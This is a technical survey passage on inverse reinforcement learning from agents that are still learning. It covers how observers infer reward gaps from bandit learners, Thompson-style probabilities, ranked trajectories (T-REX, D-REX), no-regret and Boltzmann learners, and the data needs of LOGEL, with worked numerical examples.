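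Guo and colleagues also define versions of both learners that explore more by replacing ln T in the confidence width with (T^β − 1)/β for some β between 0 and 1. Regret then grows as T^β instead of ln T. The table compares four learners on two arms with a gap of 0.5 over 10,000 rounds. The pull counts ignore noise in the averages. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages if each reward has variance 1/4, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1.

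| Learner | Pulls of the worse arm | Regret | Typical error in the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, standard widths | 62 | 31 | 0.064 |
| UCB, β = 0.25 | 210 | 105 | 0.035 |
| Elimination, standard widths | 295 | 147 | 0.041 |
| Elimination, β = 0.25 | 1,152 | 576 | 0.021 |

Within each family, more regret means a smaller error. Across families, more regret can come with a larger error, as the two middle rows show, because the theory fixes the relation only up to a constant factor. The UCB learner estimates the best arm's mean very precisely, while the elimination learner has pulled both arms equally often when it decides.

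Watching an efficient learner for longer helps the observer very little. The standard versions pull a bad arm a number of times proportional to ln T over T rounds, so the observer's error shrinks roughly as 1/√ln T. Halving the error requires four times as many pulls, and so four times ln T, which would mean extending a run of 10,000 rounds to 10¹⁶.

Arms with larger gaps have larger errors because the learner drops them sooner. Under elimination, the number of pulls is proportional to 1/Δ², so the error is roughly proportional to the gap. In the example, the typical error is 0.04 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.02 for a gap of 0.25, which is 8 per cent of the gap in both cases.

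### Exploration that reveals nothing about the gaps

The lower bound shows that the learner must explore for the observer to learn much about the gaps, but not every kind of exploration is enough. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of explore-then-commit, a learner that pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then pulls the arm with the highest average reward for the rest of the run.

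A learner that pulls arms at random and then commits to one can keep its regret from growing faster than T^(2/3), so it counts as a low-regret learner. In a long run, it also explores far more than a standard UCB learner. But only its final choice of arm depends on the rewards, so an observer learns which arm looked best and almost nothing else.

With T = 1,000 and two arms, for instance, the learner would pull each arm about 50 times before committing. By a rough calculation, it would choose the better arm about 98 per cent of the time if the gap were 0.2, and practically always if the gap were 0.6. In a single run, the two cases would nearly always look alike. An observer with many independent runs could estimate the gap from how often the learner chose wrongly, but Guo and colleagues' observer sees only one.

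What exploration reveals about an abandoned arm depends on whether the learner adjusts its exploration to what it finds. Elimination and UCB learners stop trying an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough, so the stopping time depends on the gap between that arm's expected reward and the best arm's.

#### Why a count of pulls isn't enough

One might hope to avoid assuming a particular algorithm by using a general fact about efficient learners, which is that they pull a bad arm about ln T/Δ² times. Turning this round suggests estimating the gap as

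Δ̂(a) = C₀ √(ln T / n(a))

for some constant C₀. Guo and colleagues show that this estimator is not consistent, meaning that its error doesn't vanish even in an endless run. "About" hides a constant that differs between learners, and the wrong constant multiplies the estimate by the same wrong factor however large T becomes. In a run of 10,000 rounds, 295 pulls imply a gap of 0.5 if the learner uses elimination, but only about 0.2 if it uses UCB.

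Counts would be enough if the constant C₀ were known. For elimination, an arm's final count is also its count when the learner dropped it, so the estimate 2C(n) is the same formula with C₀ = 2√2. For a standard UCB learner, C₀ = √2 would work in the limit, because the best arm's confidence width shrinks to zero. An observer who doesn't know the algorithm can't choose between these values. Counts still rank the arms, since such a learner eventually pulls better arms more often.

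For some purposes, a ranking of the arms is enough. *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studies contextual bandits, where the available arms and their features change from round to round. Its method discards the learner's exploration, including the timing that Guo and colleagues use to measure gaps, and fits a policy only to the later actions. If the learner by then picks the best arm more than half the time in every situation, the expected loss of the observer's policy shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the run's length. Kong and colleagues don't aim to recover the size of the rewards. They note that different reward parameters often rank the arms identically, and imitation can't separate them.

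### Tests on simulated learners and battery data

Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on two arms with means of 1 and 0.5 and normal noise with variance 1. Runs lasted from 500 to 5,000 rounds, and β was 0.15 or 0.25. The more exploratory learner had higher regret, and the observer's error was smaller. When they plotted mean squared error against regret instead of time, on logarithmic scales, the results for both values of β fell on nearly the same line, with a slope close to −1. The two-arm formula predicts this slope, since squaring √(Δ/regret) gives Δ/regret. With four arms, the arms furthest below the best were hardest to estimate, also as predicted.

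The battery test concerns engineers searching for the fastest safe way to charge a battery without shortening its life. They can treat each charging protocol as an arm and the battery's lifetime as the reward, and use a bandit algorithm to choose which protocol to test next. Anyone who later had the list of tests, but not the measured lifetimes, could try to estimate how good each protocol was without repeating the experiments.

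Guo and colleagues took protocols and lifetimes from an earlier study and, for each protocol, fitted a normal distribution to a mixture of real measurements and physical simulations. They then ran a UCB learner on these distributions. With 20 protocols at high temperature, the errors for the arms they tracked fell as the run grew longer. A protocol with a similar lifetime at both temperatures was easier to estimate at low temperature, because the smaller gaps between lifetimes kept the learner testing it for longer. Lifetimes ranged from 901 to 962 charging cycles at low temperature and from 573 to 1,208 at high temperature.

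The result is better evidence for the theory than for the method's readiness for the laboratory. The learner was a program whose algorithm and settings the observer knew exactly, and the simulated rewards were drawn from a normal distribution. In one version, Guo and colleagues used runs of 25,000 to 70,000 tests, each of which would wear out a real battery. In a similar experiment using data on fruit-fly genes that affect how well influenza replicates, the error for one gene hardly changed when the number of genes rose from 100 to 400.

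### When one arm says something about another

In the standard bandit, an arm the learner drops early stays poorly known. If the arms share a structure, the learner also gets information about the others when it pulls one. In a linear bandit, for example, each arm a is a list of d features, and its mean reward is the weighted sum w·a, where the weights w are unknown and the same for every arm. The observer's task is to recover w.

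*One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) solves this for a learner that uses phased elimination. In each phase, the learner pulls the remaining arms often enough to estimate their rewards to within a fraction of a tolerance ε, then drops every arm whose estimate is more than 2ε below the best one. It then halves ε and begins the next phase.

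An arm eliminated in the last phase passed the previous phase's looser test, so its gap must be of the same order as the final ε. The observer picks d such arms that lie in well-separated directions from the best arm, assigns each the same gap of slightly more than 2ε, and solves d linear equations for the weights. Guha and colleagues assume that the observer knows the best arm and its mean reward, though they note ways to relax this.

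They prove that the error relative to the length of w shrinks at a rate of

T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)),

where ω is a number above 1 that describes the set of arms near the best one. A simplified calculation explains the formula. The observer misjudges each arm's reward by about ε. If the arms lie at an angle δ from the best arm, this causes an error of about ε/δ in the weights, so wide angles are better. The constant ω says how wide they can be, with δ proportional to ε^(1/ω). The error is then about ε^(1 − 1/ω), and since reaching a tolerance of ε takes about 1/ε² pulls, substituting ε = 1/√T gives the rate.

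If the arms are spread densely over a sphere, the gap grows as the square of the angle, so ω = 2 and the rate is T^(−1/4). As ω grows without limit, the rate approaches T^(−1/2), which matches Guha and colleagues' lower bound of about √(d/T). Both rates are much faster than 1/√ln T. A learner with many nearly tied arms has to keep comparing them, and what the observer learns about the ties also determines the rewards of arms the learner abandoned long before.

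In simulations with 4,000 arms on the surfaces of three differently shaped balls, the error shrank at rates between T^(−0.41) and T^(−0.49) for six to eight features. These rates are faster than the one guaranteed for a sphere, which must hold in the worst case. With eight features on the sphere, the observer's relative error was 0.28, while the learner's own estimate in its last phase had an error of 1.14. The observer had an advantage, however, because it started out knowing the best arm and its reward.

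Guha and colleagues also simulated a film recommender, using weights and features derived from real ratings. Averaged over ten users, the relative error in a user's inferred tastes rose from 0.29 with two features to 0.50 with eight. The method therefore recovered the broad direction of a user's preferences more reliably than their details. The method works only for phased elimination, and only if suitable arms exist near the best one.

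### The reward and what the learner believes about it

Guo and colleagues' estimators first use the stopping time to recover the difference between the learner's averages, which is the learner's current estimate of the gap. The observer then relies on that estimate being close to the true gap. In their proof, most of the final error comes from the distance between the learner's averages and the true means.

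The difference between the true reward gap and the learner's estimate of it matters most early on. Suppose arm B's average reward is 0.5 lower than arm A's, but the learner has pulled B only three times and got lucky rewards. It may then estimate the gap at 0.3. An observer needs this estimate to predict the learner's next actions, which depend on it, but needs the true gap to know which arm is better and by how much.

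Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to infer the learner's beliefs. They study learners that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on what they have seen so far. The best-known example is Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The probability that it pulls an arm therefore equals the probability, given its data, that the arm is the best.

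These probabilities are hard to invert when there are many arms, so Petriconi and colleagues use a simpler learner that resembles Thompson sampling. Let m(a) be the learner's current estimate of an arm's mean and σ(a) its uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. The learner pulls arm a with probability

q(a) = v((m(a) − κ)/σ(a)).

Here v is a fixed function that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

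#### The inversion with exact probabilities

Suppose the observer knows v and all the probabilities. Applying the inverse of v gives z(a) = (m(a) − κ)/σ(a), so

m(a) = σ(a)z(a) + κ.

The observer doesn't know κ, but it is the same for every arm and cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. The believed gap between a reference arm b and arm a is

m(b) − m(a) = σ(b)z(b) − σ(a)z(a).

Petriconi and colleagues take b to be the arm pulled most over the whole run, since the observer can't be sure which arm is best.

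The observer can compute the uncertainties without seeing any rewards. When rewards and beliefs are normally distributed, the uncertainties depend only on how often the learner has pulled each arm, the learner's initial uncertainty and the variance of the noise. The observer is assumed to know the last two. If the initial variance and the noise variance are both 1 and the arms are independent, then σ(a)² = 1/(1 + n(a)).

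In the example with arms A and B, suppose the learner has pulled A 15 times and B 3 times. The uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.5. If v is the cumulative normal distribution, a believed gap of 0.3 leads the learner to pull A with probability 0.655. The observer converts this to z(A) = 0.4 and z(B) = −0.4, and recovers the gap as 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The answer is exactly what the learner believes, although the true gap is 0.5. (This example and the variations on it below are calculations.)

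An observer who knew the exact probabilities in every round could also work backwards from beliefs to rewards. If all the arms start with the same estimated mean and both variances are 1, the first pull of an arm moves its estimate halfway from that starting value to the reward received. The change in the believed gap therefore reveals the reward, up to a constant shared by all arms. The same reasoning applies to every later pull, so the observer would have the same data as the learner and could estimate the true gaps just as well, but no better.

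#### Why the inversion fails as the learner settles

An observer rarely knows the learner's exact probabilities, and errors in estimating them matter more once the learner has nearly settled on an option, because very different beliefs then produce almost the same behaviour. When the learner pulls A with probability 0.655, an error of 0.01 in the estimate changes the recovered gap by about 0.02. Suppose that later the learner has pulled A 99 times and B 15 times, believes the gap is 0.81, and now picks A with probability 0.99. An observer who estimated that probability as 0.98 would infer a gap of 0.72, and one who estimated it as 1 would infer an infinite gap.

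Petriconi and colleagues therefore invert only what they call relevant rounds. In these, the learner pulls some arm other than b, and both that arm and b have a probability of at least a chosen threshold h. If every estimated probability is within e of the true one, the error in the recovered gap in such a round is at most

c e (σ(b) + σ(a)),

where c is the steepest slope of the inverse of v between h − 2e and 1 − h + 2e. For the cumulative normal distribution and e = 0.02, a threshold of 0.2 gives c ≈ 4.1, while a threshold of 0.05 gives c ≈ 37. A low threshold lets the observer use more of the run but makes each recovered gap less reliable.

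Their main theorem adds up these errors over the relevant rounds and divides by the total number of rounds, T. If no arm's initial variance exceeds 1 and h is greater than 2e, the result is at most

c e [((√2 s + 1)√G + 2s)/√T + (M + 1)/T].

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward noise, and M is the number of times the learner pulled arms other than b. G measures the most that T rewards could reveal about the arms' means and typically grows only as ln T. For a low-regret learner with a unique best arm, the expected value of M/T goes to zero, so the whole bound also goes to zero.

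This average can be small even if the observer doesn't recover each belief more accurately, because irrelevant rounds count as zero error and a settled learner produces few relevant ones. So Petriconi and colleagues also report the average error over relevant rounds alone.

#### Getting the probabilities, and getting the learner wrong

A single action reveals little about the probability with which the learner chose it. If the learner updates its policy only after each batch of pulls, the observer can estimate each arm's probability from its frequency in the batch. With 4 arms and 20,000 rounds in batches of 500, Petriconi and colleagues' formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that every frequency is within 0.094 of the true probability. Batches of 2,000 reduce this to 0.043, but the learner then updates its policy only nine times after its first batch.

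The observer may also have the wrong formula for the learner. Petriconi and colleagues prove that the same bound holds if the true probabilities differ from the assumed ones by at most e, with an extra term for any difference between how the actual learner and their reference learner form beliefs. Thompson sampling forms the same beliefs as the reference learner when both start from the same normal distributions, so only the probabilities differ.

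That difference can still matter with few arms. In the example with 15 and 3 pulls, a Thompson learner that estimated the gap at 0.3 would pull A with probability 0.704 instead of 0.655. An observer who applied the reference formula would infer a gap of 0.40. With two arms, this mistake always exaggerates a nonzero gap, by up to 41 per cent. An observer who knew that the learner was using Thompson sampling could correct for it.

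Petriconi and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated runs on four arms with means of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the batched test, larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities. Higher thresholds made the inversion more stable but left fewer rounds to invert. Another test used the exact probabilities of Thompson sampling and two other randomised learners over 2,000 rounds, with a threshold of 0.4. The average error over relevant rounds levelled off once the learners began to settle, while the average error over all rounds kept falling because relevant rounds became rare.

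These conditions are favourable because, at a threshold of 0.4, the observer inverts only rounds in which the learner is almost equally likely to choose either of two arms, and the analysis kept only runs in which the theorem's condition on the mismatch held. Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 actions of a learner that updates after every pull, though they offer no guarantee for this method. The estimates generally improved as the learner settled, which is also when its actions reveal least about the size of the gaps.

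## What can be inferred if we know only that the learner improves?

So far the observer has known the learner's update rule, whether soft policy iteration, a gradient step or a bandit algorithm. Someone watching a person practise, or watching a program whose code is secret, may know much less. They could make the far weaker assumption that the learner improves, meaning that each policy has a higher expected return than the one before.

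If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's return is w·ψ(π), where w is the list of weights and ψ(π) the policy's feature expectations. A move from π₁ to π₂ then tells the observer that

w·(ψ(π₂) − ψ(π₁)) > 0.

Suppose a learner with three arms moves from the uniform policy to the probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The features are the arms themselves, so the feature expectations for one pull are just these probabilities. They change by −4/30, −1/30 and +5/30, and the inequality becomes

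5r₃ > 4r₁ + r₂.

The arm that gained probability has to beat a weighted average of the two that lost it. The rewards (0, 0.3, 0.9) satisfy this, but so do (0, 10, 3), which make the second arm best, and (0, −10, −1), which make the first arm best. In the last case the learner gained by avoiding a terrible second arm, although it also moved away from the best one. The observer can rule out only that the third arm is worst or ties for worst. (This example and everything worked out from it below are calculations.)

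### Why more improvements still leave a cone

Every such inequality has zero on one side, so it still holds when the reward is multiplied by a positive number. The rewards that fit therefore form a cone, as they do for a hard-optimal policy, however many updates the observer sees. Comparing the third policy with the first adds no information, because that inequality is the sum of the inequalities for the first two updates.

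Suppose the learner goes on to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and then to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The first of these moves implies r₃ > r₁ and the second implies r₃ > r₂. Together they make the original inequality redundant. The observer now knows that the third arm is best, but not which of the other two is better.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even an observer who knew the complete ordering of all policies by return could identify the reward only up to potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. (A reward that also depends on the next state can also vary in any way that preserves its average for each state and action.) With three arms, the complete ordering would show that r₂ lies exactly a third of the way from r₁ to r₃, because always pulling the second arm would tie with pulling the third arm a third of the time and the first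 arm otherwise.

A learner's history is only one chain through that ordering, and it rarely contains policies with nearly equal returns. If the learner always moved its feature expectations in the direction of the true weights w, which raises the return fastest, every step would give the same inequality, and any candidate less than 90 degrees from w would satisfy it. Steps that barely improve the return, or improve it indirectly, narrow the cone of candidates more.

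One improvement can also reveal less than the end point. If we ignore the constant that shaping can add, the rewards of three arms form a vector in a plane. The move to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) rules out half of the directions this vector could have, while learning from the end point that the third arm is best rules out two thirds.

### Learning a reward from rankings

The best-known method built on such comparisons is trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, or T-REX. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, wanted to train agents that outperform the demonstrations they learn from. The observer starts with recorded runs ranked from worst to best, and trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that better runs have higher totals. If J_i and J_j are the predicted totals for two runs and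 j ranks higher, the network minimises

−ln [exp(J_j) / (exp(J_i) + exp(J_j))].

This is a softened form of the inequality J_j > J_i. Brown and colleagues point out that a single strictly ranked pair rules out the all-zero reward, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations.

The exponentials don't fix the reward's scale. If a reward ranks every pair correctly, doubling that reward lowers the loss further, so the learned reward's size depends on when training stops. Error-free comparisons of runs reveal only their order. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons can also reveal sizes if whoever makes them errs with exactly the probabilities in this formula, which depend on the difference in return. The observer would then have to see the same pair compared many times.

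Most of the T-REX tests used rankings based on true returns. In one test, Brown and colleagues ranked runs from successive stages of a learner's training only by when they occurred. For three simulated robots, policies trained on the inferred rewards usually did about as well as those trained with the true rankings. Time order is an imperfect ranking because a learner that improves on average still has bad runs late in training. T-REX tolerated such errors fairly well, and in a separate test on a hopping robot it still worked with about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order.

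An inferred reward can fit a ranking and still be wrong, because it can give credit to anything that becomes more common as the learner improves, whether or not that earns actual reward. In the video game Pong, even with the true rankings, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games that ended without a clear win or loss.

The follow-up method, disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), does not need to observe a learner or be given a ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) clone the demonstrator's policy, add increasing amounts of random noise to it, and assume that noisier versions do worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks.

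The D-REX paper also analyses how rankings reduce ambiguity. A total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy, because that policy is at the top of the ranking. A learner that hasn't finished learning provides no such guarantee. Another result gives the number of random inequalities needed to shrink the set of possible weights by a given percentage, and seven are supposed to remove 99 per cent.

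An inequality that holds for the true reward tends to remove a smaller share of the remaining directions as the cone narrows, not always the half used in that formula. With three arms, k random true inequalities leave 1/(k + 1) of all directions on average, so seven would leave an eighth.

### When the observer knows how much worse a policy is

An inequality with a known number on one side can limit the size of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who sees one optimal policy and several worse ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. For each worse policy, the observer knows an upper bound ξ on how far its return falls below the optimal return from any state. An early and a late policy of the same learner would fit this description if the late one were optimal.

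The rewards for which a policy is optimal have the form V(s) − γE[V(s')] − c(s,a), where c(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s. The optimal policy shows only that these losses aren't negative. Poiani and colleagues prove that a worse policy also puts an upper limit on them, because its expected discounted total loss can't exceed ξ from any state.

In the two-state task, let the worse policy be the learner's initial coin-tossing, which falls short of the best policy by 0.75 from X and 1.25 from Y. Suppose the observer knows only that ξ = 1.25. Writing c_X for the loss from staying in X and c_Y for the loss from switching out of Y, the limits are

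0.75c_X + 0.25c_Y ≤ 1.25

0.25c_X + 0.75c_Y ≤ 1.25.

Neither loss can then exceed 1.67. The true losses, 0.5 and 1.5, fit. The optimal policy alone couldn't exclude the pairs (0.001, −50) and (1000, −501) for I_X and I_Y, but these limits exclude both, since they imply losses of about 50 and 500. Very small rewards such as (0.001, −0.002) remain, because ξ is only an upper bound. The observer would need a minimum shortfall to exclude those. (Poiani and colleagues also restrict rewards to values between 0 and 1, which this example leaves out.)

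The worse policy helps only if it takes actions that the optimal one avoids, and it helps most if those actions lose little reward. An amateur who drives exactly like the professional adds no information, and neither does one if the known bound on how much worse they drive is so loose that any driver would satisfy it. The bound also has to be in the same units as the reward, so the observer has to get it from a source other than the behaviour.

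### Learners with low regret

In 1998, Russell asked whether an observer could infer rewards during learning. He returned to the question with three colleagues in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026). The paper replaces the exact update rule with a broad assumption about where the learning leads. One of its examples is a recommendation system for someone who is still finding out which films they like.

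The learner acts for T rounds without discounting and receives rewards without noise. The observer sees the learner's states and actions and gives a new estimate of the reward in every round. The aim is for the total error to grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than T, so that the average error per round goes to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that little changes if the observer gives a single estimate at the end instead.

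The first of two kinds of learner is a no-regret learner, which has low regret in the same sense as the bandit learners, at most f(T) in total. It can get worse for long stretches, but it has to end up choosing well almost all the time. A learner that merely improves could stop improving while it is still choosing badly.

The second is a Boltzmann learner, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(R̂(a)/α), where R̂ is its current estimate of the rewards. The estimate converges to the true rewards, in that its largest error for any action, summed over T rounds, grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Because the temperature α is fixed, the learner keeps choosing worse actions. With rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 and α = 1, its probabilities settle at about 0.21, 0.28 and 0.51, and its average reward per round is then about 0.36 below that of the best action. Its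 regret therefore grows in proportion to T, so it is not a no-regret learner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways:

| Error measure | What it compares | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | True reward of the best action and of the action that the estimate ranks first | Sublinear error guaranteed | Conjecture |
| KL divergence | Boltzmann policies for the estimated and true rewards | No guarantee possible | Conjecture |
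| Maximum norm | Estimated and true rewards, for the action with the largest error | No guarantee possible | Sublinear error guaranteed |

The entries are the same for tasks with one state and tasks with many. With many states, the observer estimates the optimal action values instead of the rewards.

#### Predicting the best action

For a no-regret learner with one state, the observer can copy the learner's previous action by estimating a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all the others. The observer's loss in each round then equals the learner's loss in the round before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T), where the 1 covers the first round, before the observer has seen anything.

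Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound of S + f(T) on the error from copying the learner's last action in each state, where S is the number of states. As they define the error, the bound seems to require that mistakes be reversible. Suppose the first choice leads permanently either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per round or to one that gives 0. An observer who must guess that choice before seeing the learner act may guess wrongly, and then loses almost T in total reward.

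#### Why no method can guarantee the reward values

The proof of impossibility uses a learner that takes the first action in every round. With three actions, this learner has no regret if the rewards are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and none if they are (1, 0, 0). The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it must give the same estimates. The two rewards are 0.82 apart in Euclidean distance, so the observer's errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.82 in each round. Over T rounds, the total error is therefore at least 0.41T in one of the cases.

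Both rewards sum to 1, so they don't differ by a constant, which is what shaping could add. They also lead to different Boltzmann policies, and the same argument rules out a guarantee for KL divergence.

This learner was lucky to start with a best action, and would have had high regret if the second action had been best. But a learner that doesn't rely on luck can be equally uninformative. Since rewards here have no noise, it could try each action once and then stay with the best one. For any rewards between 0 and 1, its regret would never exceed the number of actions minus 1, and its behaviour would reveal only which action was best. This calculation works for the same reason as the explore-then-commit example for noisy bandits.

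### Learners that keep making mistakes

A Boltzmann learner gives more away because it keeps taking every action at a rate that depends on the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an averaging estimator, which treats the share of rounds in which the learner took each action as if it were a settled Boltzmann policy. If p(a) is that share and K the number of actions, the estimate is

R(a) = α[ln p(a) − average of ln p over the actions] + σ/K.

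The last term, the normalisation, fixes the constant that shaping could add, so the observer has to know σ, the sum of the true rewards. Suppose the learner takes three actions 208, 281 and 511 times in 1,000 rounds, with α = 1 and σ = 1.2. The term in brackets is then −0.40, −0.10 and 0.50 for the three actions, and adding σ/3 = 0.4 gives rewards of 0, 0.30 and 0.90.

With many states, the observer applies the formula in each state and must know the sum of the optimal action values there. These S sums, one for each state, contain exactly the information that shaping hides, so without them the observer could still recover the reward up to shaping.

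The estimate has two sources of error. The shares differ from the learner's probabilities by chance, and they include early rounds in which the learner was still mistaken about the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for one state and with probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error in round t is at most

(2α/κ) √(2 ln(2K(T − 1)/ε)/(t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(κ(t − 1)).

Here f(t) bounds the learner's own accumulated error, and κ is the smallest probability of any action in either the observed shares or the policy for the true reward. If f grows as √t, the observer's total error grows roughly as √T. The guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action.

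The division by κ makes it hard to infer the reward from a near-optimal learner. In the example, κ would be about 0.21 and the factor 2α/κ about 10. If α were 0.1 instead of 1, the learner would eventually take the worst action about once in 8,000 rounds, and the factor would be about 1,600.

#### What the conjectures leave open

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that, for a Boltzmann learner with one state, some method keeps the total KL divergence to the order of √(KT)/α. They conjecture a similar bound for many states. They also show that a small KL divergence implies a small best-response distance, so proving the conjectures would fill both gaps in the table.

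With one state, if every estimated reward is within δ of the true one, the action with the highest estimated reward is at most 2δ worse than the best, and the KL divergence is at most δ²/(2α²). A calculation from the paper's theorem therefore shows that the averaging estimator already achieves sublinear error on both measures once the learner has tried every action. The conjectured bound contains no κ, so the main open question is whether some method avoids the penalty for rarely chosen actions.

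Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model also relies on a strong assumption. A learner can settle on exactly these probabilities only if it estimates the rewards perfectly, which people may not do.

### What comes from the update rule and what from improvement

The three-arm learner moved from the uniform policy to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The table compares the rewards an observer would infer from that one move under different assumptions.

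| Assumption about the learner | r₂ − r₁ | r₃ − r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration, α = 1 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Plain gradient with a logit for each arm, η = 1 | 1.22 | 2.75 |
| Softmax policy mirror ascent, η = 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Improvement only | Any value | More than 0.2 × (r₂ − r₁) |

All three update rules put the arms in the same order but give different gap sizes, and mirror ascent also gives a different ratio between the gaps. The improvement is the same in every row, so these sizes and ratios come from the rule. Knowing only that the learner improves isn't enough to determine even the order of the arms.

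Conversely, an observer who knows the learner's update rule doesn't need the learner to improve, because the exact inversion of soft updates and LOGEL both work even when an update lowers the return.

Knowing that the learner improves rules out the zero reward and the exact reverse of the true reward, as it did for the learner that couldn't tell X from Y. If the observer also knows that the learner's regret is low, it can identify a best or nearly best action, but it could do that by watching only the late rounds.

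The averaging estimator does not use the fact that the learner improves. Its final estimate would be the same if the learner's actions were shuffled into a random order, and would be more accurate if the learner had converged before the observer arrived.

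## How much data does each kind of inference need?

Most of the inversions so far started from exact action probabilities. An observer who has only records of states and actions must first estimate those probabilities, and any errors in the estimates carry over into the inferred reward.

Suppose the learner visits a state n times and takes the better of two actions with probability p. The observed share of that action has variance p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much, so the estimated log-odds have a variance of about

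1/(n p(1 − p)).

This is 4/n at p = 0.5 and about 101/n at p = 0.99. With 1,000 visits, the standard error is 0.06 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. A nearly deterministic policy is costly to invert because the rare action limits the precision, and at p = 0.99 the learner takes it only about 10 times in 1,000 visits. In 100 visits, there is a 37 per cent chance that the learner never takes it, and the estimated log-odds are then infinite. (This variance and the numerical examples below are calculations, not published results.)

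A precise estimate of the log-odds can still give an imprecise estimate of the reward. Suppose a learner chooses between two options whose rewards differ by D. A soft-optimal learner has log-odds of D/α. A natural-gradient learner that starts with equal probabilities has log-odds of D times the sum of its step sizes so far. If the observer knows α or the step sizes, a given percentage error in the log-odds causes the same percentage error in D. When the two options are almost equally likely, the log-odds are close to zero, so even a small error in them causes a large percentage error in D.

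| Probability of the better option | Variance of the log-odds | Visits needed to estimate D with a standard error of 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.0/n | 251,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.3/n | 11,000 |
| 0.917 | 13/n | 5,700 |
| 0.99 | 101/n | 12,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,001/n | 52,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,001/n | 295,000 |

Inverting a policy requires the fewest records when the policy takes the better option about 92 per cent of the time. A natural-gradient learner with D = 1 and η = 0.24 reaches that rate after 10 steps and passes 99.98 per cent after about 38. An observer who starts at step 38 needs roughly 50 times as many records as one who starts at step 10.

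### What early and late records contain

Early policies usually spread their visits over more states. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid. An observer who watches only the expert never finds out what the driver would do in those situations.

In the two-state task, a learner that tosses a coin at every step spends half its time in X. With α = 0.1, the converged learner moves to Y almost at once and then leaves Y about once every 3.3 million steps. In a run of 10,000 steps starting from X, the converged learner would therefore usually visit X only once and would almost certainly never leave Y.

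Late policies sometimes cover parts of the task that early policies rarely reach. Suppose a learner must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, to reach the last room of a building, and any mistake sends it back to the entrance. Choosing at random, it gets there about once in a million attempts, whereas a trained learner gets there nearly every time. The last room may therefore appear only in late records, even though early records show more of the alternatives near the entrance.

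Late updates of a gradient learner are also hard to measure individually. For a plain-gradient learner with a logit for each of two options, D = 1 and η = 1, one step raises the log-odds by 0.5 from p = 0.5 but by only 0.02 from p = 0.99, where the sampling variance of the estimated log-odds is about 25 times as large. To measure the change with a standard error of 10 per cent of its size, the observer needs about 3,300 records of each policy at p = 0.5 and about 52 million at p = 0.99.

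Comparing policies many steps apart helps because the change between them is larger. With soft policy iteration, the observer can also treat the late policies as a single policy. Ten batches of 100 records from a nearly converged learner are about as informative as 1,000 records from its final policy.

### What limits LOGEL

Ramponi and colleagues prove two error bounds for LOGEL, their least-squares method for learners that follow the gradient. In the first, the observer knows the policy parameters and step sizes but has to estimate the Jacobians G_t, which describe how the feature expectations respond to each parameter. There are m updates, n trajectories for each policy, k policy parameters and q reward features. With high probability, the error in the estimated weights is at most of order

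‖w − ŵ‖ ≤ (M/λ) · √(kq ln(2/δ)/(2n)) · [√(ln(kq)/m) + √(kq)].

M bounds the size of the Jacobians, and δ is part of the probability that the bound fails. The middle factor comes from estimating each Jacobian from n trajectories. Quadrupling n halves that factor and therefore the whole bound.

The number of updates appears only in the first term in square brackets. With 20 parameters and 5 features, the bracket is 12.1 for one update and approaches 10 as the number of updates grows. If λ stayed the same, watching more updates could therefore reduce this bound by at most 18 per cent.

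#### Why more updates leave a bias

The term √(kq) remains because LOGEL uses the estimated Jacobians twice, and their errors don't cancel when squared. With one parameter and one feature, the estimate is

ŵ = Σ Ĝ_t(θ_{t+1} − θ_t) / Σ Ĝ_t²,

taking η = 1. Suppose the true Jacobian is 1 at every step and the estimate has an error with mean zero and variance 25/n. Over many updates, the errors in the numerator average out. The squared errors in the denominator don't, so the denominator is too large by a factor of 1 + 25/n. With 100 trajectories per policy, the estimate settles at 0.8 times the true weight however many updates the observer sees. With 400, it settles at 0.94.

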